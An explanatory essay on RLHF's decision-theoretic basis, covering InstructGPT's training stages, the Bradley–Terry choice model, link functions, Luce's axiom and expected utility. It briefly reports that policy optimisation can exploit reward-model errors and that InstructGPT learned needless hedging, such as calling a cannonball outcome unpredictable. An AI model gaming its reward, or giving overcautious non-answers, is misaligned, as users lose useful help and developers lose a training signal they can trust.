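# The decision theory behind reinforcement learning from human feedback

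## How comparisons turn a text predictor into a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Labellers read a prompt with some candidate answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers developed the method around 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and within three years they had applied it to text summaries. It became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released in November 2022.

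Decision theory is the study of how people choose among options and how they ought to. Its central concept is utility, a number assigned to each option so that better options get higher numbers. Under uncertainty, a chooser can pick the option with the highest expected utility. RLHF is similar in that the reward model resembles an estimate of somebody's utility function, and the last stage of training resembles maximising its expected value. Some of these similarities are exact and others are loose, and telling which is which requires going through the procedure stage by stage.

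### What prediction leaves out

A pretrained language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("learn" and "-ing", for instance), and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $m$ tokens, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

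where $y_{<j}$ stands for the part of the answer that comes before token $j$. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to make real text as probable as possible under this formula. It takes a great deal of text: more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

That objective does not include helping a user. On the web, the line "What is the capital of France?" may well come from a quiz, in which case the best prediction of what follows is another question. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where a pretrained model might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a model with further training replies that the capital is Paris. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, behaved similarly. Asked in French for a short story about a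 frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported another example from Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might set out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the text of a random web page.

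These failures occurred because the pretraining objective had no term that favoured a helpful continuation over a merely likely one, not because GPT-3 lacked the knowledge to answer. Users could often get a proper answer by placing a few worked examples before the question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said that further training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and gave as its reason that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

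### The InstructGPT procedure

Later work followed the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, the largest with 175 billion parameters. To supply the human feedback, they hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers the way the researchers did.

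The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. Of the 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 came from the labellers, because customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Some of the labellers' prompts were variants that the team built from a single instruction by swapping in different examples. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. But human ratings of its answers kept improving, so the team trained it for 16 passes.

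A second limitation of demonstrations is that they show one acceptable answer, but not which of two other answers is better or what to avoid. The second stage supplies this information. For each of 33,207 training prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the fine-tuned model. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The labelling screen encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and the team dropped the tied pairs before fitting anything. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

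If a labeller ranks C above B and B above A, the ranking also places C above A, whether or not the labeller would have picked C when shown only those two. One person's ranking for one prompt therefore cannot contain a contradiction. Evidence of inconsistency has to come from other sources, such as repeated questions or disagreement between people.

The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). The team hired a second group without a screening test and did not train on its judgements. That group agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), so screening does not seem to have produced the agreement. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably call their rates quite high for such a complex task. Still, on more than a quarter of comparisons, a different labeller would have recorded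 the opposite preference, and we cannot tell from the percentage alone how many of these disagreements were careless slips and how many were real differences of opinion.

The third stage fits the reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training raises the score of the answer that the labeller ranked higher and lowers the score of the other, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. The many pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the network overfitted within a single pass. Feeding in all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

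To test whether the scores carried over to other people, the team split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Labellers agreed with each other about as often, so a model that gives everybody the same score could not have done much better.

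In the fourth stage, labellers no longer judge the answers. The language model receives one of 31,144 customer prompts and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the language model's probabilities towards answers that score well. The team ran 256,000 rounds of this. The objective also penalises moving away from the fine-tuned model, because the score only approximates labellers' judgement and training can exploit its errors. Another term mixes in some of the original pretraining text to limit a loss of performance on standard language benchmarks.

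Labellers then preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the others. InstructGPT also beat the model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time, which is a more useful figure for judging what the labellers' comparisons contributed. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%.

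OpenAI hired and instructed the people who made these judgements, and its instructions affected the model. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to reverse that order in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction about uncertainty caused such hedging: labellers favoured cautious answers, the reward model learned this preference, and optimisation amplified it. They describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

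### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

In InstructGPT, comparisons drove the last and most important stage of training, but developers now use other signals as well. Lambert divides post-training, the umbrella term for everything after pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a unit test grades the answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that the first teaches form, the second taste and the third judgement. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only ten thousand checkable problems. DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, relied more on checkable problems and added preference-based reward models near the end, for general requests. Developers may skip preferences altogether when a program can check every prompt, as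 *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains for a model whose makers did not want a noisy reward model in the loop. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes fine-tuning and imitation of a larger model, followed by one stage of reinforcement learning that combines reward models, program checks and task success. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely run the pipeline just once, and they keep revising the preference data and the reward model as they go. Comparisons are still used for qualities that no program can grade, such as tone, tact, and the choice of what to mention.

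### Terms from decision theory

Whether a reward is a utility depends on what "utility" means. Explaining that takes a few definitions, and the example of a diner choosing lunch can illustrate most of them.

A *preference relation* ranks options by "at least as good as". The diner considers curry at least as good as soup, and soup at least as good as a sandwich. The relation is *transitive* if rankings carry over from one pair to the next, so the diner must also consider curry at least as good as a sandwich. It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed. It would be incomplete if the diner had no view on how curry compares with an unfamiliar dish, which differs from liking the two equally. Zeng and colleagues state both conditions for the strict relation "preferred to". Their version rules out ties, but the InstructGPT labelling screen invited them, so "at least as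 good as" fits the practice better.

If there are finitely many options and the preference relation is complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number, its *utility* $u$, so that better options always get higher numbers. For example, curry could get 3, soup 2 and a sandwich 1. If the numbers only record the order, the utility is *ordinal*, and 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well. *Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps. On a cardinal reading, 3, 2 and 1 mean that curry beats soup by as much as soup beats the sandwich, so 100, 2 and 1 describe different preferences. Cardinal utilities can still be rescaled from $u$ to $au + b$ with $a$ positive, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because this keeps the proportions between gaps.

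The classical way to show that one gap in utility is larger than another uses a *lottery*, a gamble that yields each of several options with a stated probability. Suppose a diner prefers curry to soup and soup to a sandwich, and the canteen offers either a guaranteed soup or a mystery box that is equally likely to hold curry or a sandwich. The diner's ranking is not enough to determine the choice. If curry, soup and the sandwich have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the box has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$, the same as the soup. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the box has an expected utility of 50.5, so the diner should choose the box.

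John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some cardinal utility. Lambert describes this theorem as the theoretical justification for building reward functions from preferences, but adds that its assumptions hold less well in practice. For example, people's preferences change over time, and the way a screen displays the options can affect what they choose.

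A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole answer. If the prompt is "Hello", a policy might give "Hi" a probability of 70% and "Good morning" a probability of 30%. For a given prompt, a policy is therefore a lottery over answers.

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from an earlier policy $\pi_0$:

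$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the old policy gave two greetings probability 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an answer to which the old one gave none. Swapping the two policies in this example gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

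### The labeller's choice and the developer's choice

In RLHF, the labeller chooses between answers and the developer chooses a policy. Discussions of RLHF often conflate these two decision problems, but decision theory plays a different role in each.

The reward model describes choices the labeller has already made. It belongs to a family of choice models that, as Zeng and colleagues recount, researchers first used to study how people tell similar stimuli apart and how travellers in cities choose a mode of transport. Such a model succeeds if it fits the observed choices. If a labeller prefers the long answer on Monday and the short one on Tuesday, the model has to account for both choices without treating either as an error, usually by adding random noise to the utilities.

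Under the procedure, the developer should choose the policy with the highest expected score after the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is advice, not a prediction of how developers behave. It can be bad advice even when the reward model fits the labellers perfectly, because a score that predicts choices well may still be the wrong thing to maximise. Lambert makes a related point using a distinction between choosing something and judging it better, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, and Hume's warning that no "ought" follows from an "is".

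Describing how people choose is easily confused with justifying a training method, because both can use the same formula. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues introduces "expected reward minus a cost" as one more description of human choice, suited to people with limited capacity to process information, and then points to it as a foundation for alignment methods. That second use needs its own justification, since a formula that captures how tired or hurried people choose gives a developer no reason to choose that way.

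The labeller's problem also differs from the developer's in ways that algebra can't fix. The labeller judges on behalf of a user whose purpose they often have to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller may understand a prompt differently from how the user meant it. The labeller also compares finished answers, each of them certain, while the developer chooses a lottery over answers. No labeller in the InstructGPT project had to choose between a guaranteed mediocre answer and an even chance of an excellent or a terrible one. The developer makes that kind of trade-off for every prompt, using numbers that came from the labellers' easier comparisons.

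### Three answers to one prompt

A small example illustrates both problems. Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, and only three answers, A, B and C, are possible. The reference policy, the model after fine-tuning but before any training on preferences, gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Labellers prefer B in 2/3 of comparisons between A and B, and C in 3/4 of comparisons between B and C. They never compare A with C.

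The descriptive problem is to find scores for A, B and C that reproduce the 2/3 and the 3/4, then use them to predict how often C would beat A. The prescriptive problem is to choose new probabilities to replace 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Here the evidence conflicts with the starting point, because the answer that does best in comparisons is the one the reference policy rarely gives.

The fraction 2/3 is ambiguous. Each labeller may choose B two times in three, or two thirds of the labellers may always choose B while the rest always choose A. If each person judges the pair only once, both cases produce the same data.

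## The Bradley–Terry model of how people choose

Suppose labellers prefer answer B to answer A in 2/3 of comparisons. A shared utility function can't explain this split, because everyone who followed it would choose the same answer unless the two were tied. A random utility model adds a random term to each answer's utility and assumes that each person picks the answer with the highest total. The answer with the higher utility is then usually chosen, and it is chosen more often when the difference in utility is larger.

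The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this idea in 1927 while studying how people perceive physical stimuli, and gave the noise a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains that it appealed to economists because a person who draws new noise before every choice produces the same frequencies as a population where people have fixed but differing utilities, each is asked once, and nobody makes a mistake. The model can therefore describe the 2/3 whether it comes from noise in each person's choices or from differences between people. That is convenient for prediction, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide whose judgement to follow.

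Others arrived at a model close to Thurstone's in different ways. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank the players in a tournament from their results. He gave each player a positive strength $p$, set the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, and showed how to find the strengths that make the actual results most probable. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula, which is now named after them, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated in 1972 and published in 1974, connected Luce's formula to people who maximise a utility with one particular kind of noise.

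### From noise to the logistic curve

That noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which McFadden calls Weibull and other writers call double exponential. A standard Gumbel variable falls below a value $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Its density is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right.

Let two answers have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be independent Gumbel noise, and write $d = s_1 - s_2$. The labeller picks answer 1 if $s_1 + \varepsilon_1 > s_2 + \varepsilon_2$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + d$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $t$, this has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. To get the overall probability, we average over all values of $t$, weighting each by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$:

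$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t+d)}\right) e^{-t} \exp\!\left(-e^{-t}\right) dt = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\!\left(-(1+e^{-d})\,e^{-t}\right) dt.$$

Substituting $v = e^{-t}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_0^\infty e^{-(1+e^{-d})v}\, dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d).$$

The result is the logistic function $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve that is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when answer 1 leads by 1, and 0.95 when it leads by 3. Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{s_1}$ gives $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which is Zermelo's formula with strength $p = e^{s}$. The odds that answer 1 wins are $e^{d}$.

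Labellers may be more or less careful than standard Gumbel noise implies. A more general version of the model therefore sets the probability of choosing answer 1 to $\sigma(\eta(u_1-u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the answers' utilities and $\eta$ is the labeller's choice sharpness. A labeller makes few errors when $\eta$ is high and chooses at random when it is zero. Comparisons can identify only the product of $\eta$ and the utility gap, so they can't distinguish strong preferences with unreliable judgement from mild preferences with reliable judgement.

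### Fitting the scores

The reward model $r$ has to supply scores that make the labellers' recorded choices probable. For each comparison, let $y_w$ be the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. As Lambert explains, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

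The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of features such as length and number of spelling mistakes, $r = w \cdot \phi$. The score difference would then be $w \cdot (\phi_w - \phi_l)$, and minimising $L$ would be ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and keeps the same loss.

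Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength of $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's current lead. The push is 0.01 if the network already gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.9 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The push never reaches zero, so when labellers always choose C over B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the fitted gap then depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for extreme parameters.

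The network also has to learn from very few comparisons per answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank chatbots. The leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one, which is too few to estimate a separate score for every answer, and separate scores would not cover new answers anyway. The network has to infer an answer's score from how labellers judged answers with similar features. Sun and colleagues prove that its score differences converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the true reward varies smoothly with the features, and pairs with very unequal rewards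 are rare.

We can fit the model to the three explanations of the Moon landing by hand. Labellers chose B over A in 2/3 of comparisons, or odds of 2 to 1, so B scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than A. They chose C over B in 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1, so C scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than B. Setting A's score at 0 puts B at 0.69 and C at $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. The model then predicts that C should beat A with odds of 6 to 1, or in 6/7 (0.857) of cases, although no labeller compared the two.

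Setting A at 0 was arbitrary, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the differences, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference answer removes this freedom. Doubling every score in the example, however, would raise the predicted probability of choosing C over A from 6/7 to 36/37, although Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because only differences count. For a given link function, the data do fix the scale of the scores, but not how much of it comes from utility and how much from choice sharpness.

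### How much the choice of curve matters

A link function is the curve that turns a score difference into a probability of being chosen. The logistic function is one option, and McFadden lists three others that statisticians had used. Fitting each of them to the same two win rates gives these predictions for C against A:

| Link function | Distribution of the difference in noise | B's lead over A | C's lead over B | Predicted rate of C over A |
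|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Logistic | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.857 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | Normal | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.865 |
| Arctangent | Cauchy | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| Linear | Uniform | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.917 |

The leads are in different units, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The arctangent and linear curves represent rather extreme views of human error. Under the arctangent curve, blunders stay fairly common however far apart the answers are, while under the linear curve they stop once the gap passes a certain size.

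Thurstone's curve and the logistic curve are much harder to tell apart. Even a team that knew the first two win rates exactly would need roughly 7,000 comparisons of A with C for the difference between 0.857 and 0.865 to reach two standard errors. The InstructGPT team collected one judgement for most comparisons. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to a better fit in chess ratings and to mathematical convenience, which seems reason enough when the predictions are this close.

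The logistic and normal curves give different predictions for pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. If five answers are ranked and each beats the one below it in 3/4 of comparisons, the logistic curve predicts that the worst will beat the best 1.2% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 0.35%. Developers who care about rare upsets therefore have some reason to consider the choice of link function, but for such pairs labellers' carelessness probably matters more than either formula.

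### The allowance for careless labellers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the Bradley–Terry model into deep reinforcement learning and dealt with this carelessness explicitly. Labellers watched two one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which was better. A network gave a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The logistic function turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a labeller would prefer one to the other. If a labeller called the clips equally good, each got half a vote, and the team discarded pairs that the labeller could not compare. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, explanation C is about 311 points above A.

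"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On the robot tasks, fitting a network to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

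Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The probability of choosing the first clip becomes

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05,$$

which never rises above 0.95. Their reason was that people slip at some constant rate, even on obvious pairs, whereas the logistic curve implies that errors vanish as the gap grows. The allowance limits the damage from a slip. If one answer leads by 5 and the labeller clicks on the other by mistake, the plain formula gives this a probability of 0.7% and a loss of about 5. With the allowance the probability is 5.6%, and no single comparison can ever cost more than about 3.

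The allowance also changes the worked example more than Thurstone's curve does. If a tenth of the judgements are random, the attentive judgements must favour the preferred option more often than the overall rates of 2/3 and 3/4, so B's score rises to 0.78 and C's to 2.03. But the predicted rate of C over A falls from 0.857 to 0.846, because the random judgements dilute it. Christiano and colleagues removed several other components of their method one at a time to measure what each contributed, but not this one, so how much it helped is unknown. The standard loss for chatbot reward models, given above, leaves it out.

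### What the model assumes about labellers

The model gives each answer a single score that does not depend on the answer it is compared with, whatever the link function. It therefore cannot represent a labeller who focuses on accuracy when comparing A with B but on tone when comparing B with C. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption a little by giving each answer a probability distribution over scores, with Bradley–Terry as a special case.

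The noise must also be the same for every pair. Suppose two explanations of the Moon landing are identical except that one gets the year wrong. Labellers who notice will almost always choose the correct one, however minor the mistake. If two explanations take entirely different approaches, labellers may well waver even when one is considerably better for a six-year-old, because the answers are hard to compare. The model can represent reliable choices only by a large gap in scores and wavering only by a small one, so a score gap may partly reflect how easy the answers were to compare.

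A more distinctive consequence is that odds multiply along a chain, which is how the example combined 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 to get 6 to 1. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this property Luce's Product Rule and describe it as the classical characterisation of the model for choices between two options. If a labeller judges all three pairs with fresh noise each time, the chance of preferring B to A, C to B and A to C is $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac17 = \tfrac1{14}$. The chance of the opposite cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac67$, which is also $\tfrac1{14}$. Under Bradley–Terry the two directions are always equally likely, so any contradictions come only from noise. If labellers tended to go round in one direction, no set of scores could reproduce that pattern under this model.

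Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker requirement. If B beats A at least half the time and C beats B at least half the time, C must beat A at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. In this example, C would have to beat A in at least 3/4 of comparisons. Every model with one score per answer and a fixed, rising link function implies this, including all four in the table. A measured rate of 0.80 would therefore count against the logistic curve but not against giving each answer a single score. A rate of 0.70, if it were not due to sampling error, would rule out all of these models.

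Raheja and Pochhi say the model's assumptions are violated in practice because people's preferences sometimes run in cycles and labellers differ. Differences between labellers can produce cycles in their combined preferences. According to the lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2*, a mixture of people who each follow the logistic model can violate even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if B beats A and C beats B at least half the time, then C beats A at least half the time. Raheja and Pochhi still list Bradley–Terry as the preference model behind standard RLHF and newer methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

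### Luce's axiom and the red bus

Luce started from an axiom and not from noise. His axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. If a diner is twice as likely to choose curry as soup, this remains true after the canteen adds a salad, though both may lose some customers to it. The axiom implies that the chance of choosing option $i$ from a menu of any size is

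$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which reduces to Bradley–Terry when the menu has two options. Independent Gumbel noise leads to the same formula, and Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, starts from that noise for a menu of any length. A labeller who had to pick one of the three Moon landing explanations would choose A, B and C with probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom gives absurd results when two options are nearly the same. His example used recordings of a Debussy quartet and of one Beethoven symphony under two conductors, but most textbooks use buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in color. Luce's formula then gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, whereas a sensible prediction would keep the car at 1/2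 and give each bus 1/4.

The formula fails here because it treats each option's noise as independent. Anything that makes the commuter favour the blue bus on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, also makes the red bus more attractive. Economists therefore developed the nested logit model, in which similar options share part of their noise. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents a version in which the car's share can range from 1/3, when the two buses have entirely separate noise, to 1/2, when they share all of it.

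Language models often produce close paraphrases of the same answer, which creates the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B 1/3 of the time, and are then asked to pick the best of A, B and a close paraphrase of B. Luce's formula gives A a share of 1/5 and each version of B a share of 2/5. If labellers regard the two versions as interchangeable, A should keep its 1/3 and the two versions should split the other 2/3.

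Comparisons of two answers at a time cannot reveal this problem. McFadden's example has two bicycles that differ only in colour, and a pony. People are equally likely to choose either item in every pair, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal scores. Offered all three, they choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time, but equal scores predict a third for each. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that some other noise distributions produce exactly the same probabilities for pairs as Gumbel noise, and that only choices among three or more options can identify the noise as Gumbel. Pairwise data can still test the Product Rule and strong stochastic transitivity, if enough people compare every pair among the same three answers.

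How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the data. The standard loss predicts only choices between two answers, so it doesn't use the formula for longer menus. But some methods fit whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that the labeller picks the best answer from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on, following Luce's formula each time. Near-duplicate answers then distort the scores. Splitting the rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, avoids Luce's formula for long menus, but it still assumes that the other answers on the screen do not affect how a labeller orders any two.

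### When the order of the scores is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward modelling without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If a developer generates 500 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same answer. It is enough for labellers to be right more often than not, and more often as the gap between answers widens, whatever the exact curve relating accuracy to the gap. McFadden describes a precedent in econometrics, a method published by Charles Manski in 1975 that chooses the weights in a utility function to maximise the number of correctly predicted choices. The method is robust because it doesn't assume a particular link function, but it wastes some information.

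If only the order of the answers matters, simpler methods than Bradley–Terry might work as well. Sun and colleagues tried an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison without seeing the other answer. They used the classifier's confidence that the answer won as its score. An answer paired with a weak one gets undeserved credit, but this should average out if the pairs are chosen at random.

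They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using three open language models, a fine-tuned version of each, and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing "golden" reward models supplied the labels instead of people. The team added errors by drawing each choice from a logistic curve, with a choice sharpness between 0.5 and 10, which made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. To test each newly trained reward model, they generated 500 answers, kept the one it ranked highest, and scored that answer with the golden model.

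The classifiers generally did better and declined less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry won when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data probably contain more errors than that. If InstructGPT's labellers disagreed only because of independent slips, their 72.6% agreement would imply an error rate of at least 16%. Bradley–Terry lost even on labels that a logistic curve had generated, which satisfied its assumptions exactly. How well a reward model picked winners evidently depended more on other things than on having the right choice model.

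The simulated labellers' choices were all based on one underlying score, so the experiment could not test whether people have such a score. This matters especially for another of the paper's findings, that reward models improved when labellers compared answers to different prompts, above all when the answers to any one prompt were much alike. It is doubtful that a person can put a limerick and a tax calculation on a single scale, as a golden model can.

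Order consistency is also not enough when the developer has to weigh probabilities, as with the diner's mystery box. An equal chance of A or C has an expected score of 0.90, which is higher than the 0.69 from always giving B, but raising B's score to 1.70 reverses this without changing the order of the three. Sun and colleagues limit their claim that order consistency is enough to settings such as picking the best of a sample, which is what they tested. They did not use reinforcement learning in the test, partly because they would have had to fine-tune a separate language model for each of the 12,000 set-ups.

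The gaps between scores also matter when training penalises moving away from the starting model, as InstructGPT's final stage did. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution to this kind of problem, which is to multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. Stretching the gaps changes this solution even if the order of the scores stays the same. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that they could reduce the true rewards in Atari games to little more than their signs, but they considered this unsuitable for the robots, where the relative sizes of rewards mattered for learning.

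## What a reward score measures

The three explanations of the Moon landing have scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.79 because those numbers reproduce the labellers' choices. But the last stage of training averages the scores, so a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time counts as worth 0.90. Averages are informative for some numbers, such as temperatures, but not for others, such as house numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which averaging utilities makes sense.

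### The expected utility theorem

The advice to weigh probabilities as well as outcomes is much older than the theorem. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility scale from a person's preferences among lotteries. Their theorem, which *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states compactly, applies to preferences that satisfy four axioms:

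1. *Completeness*: the person can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed.
2. *Transitivity*: the rankings of lotteries carry over from one pair to the next.
3. *Continuity*: if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
4. *Independence*: if X is at least as good as Y, this remains true after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

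If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person prefers lottery $X$ to lottery $Y$ exactly when $X$ has the higher expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that $X$ yields outcome $x$. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

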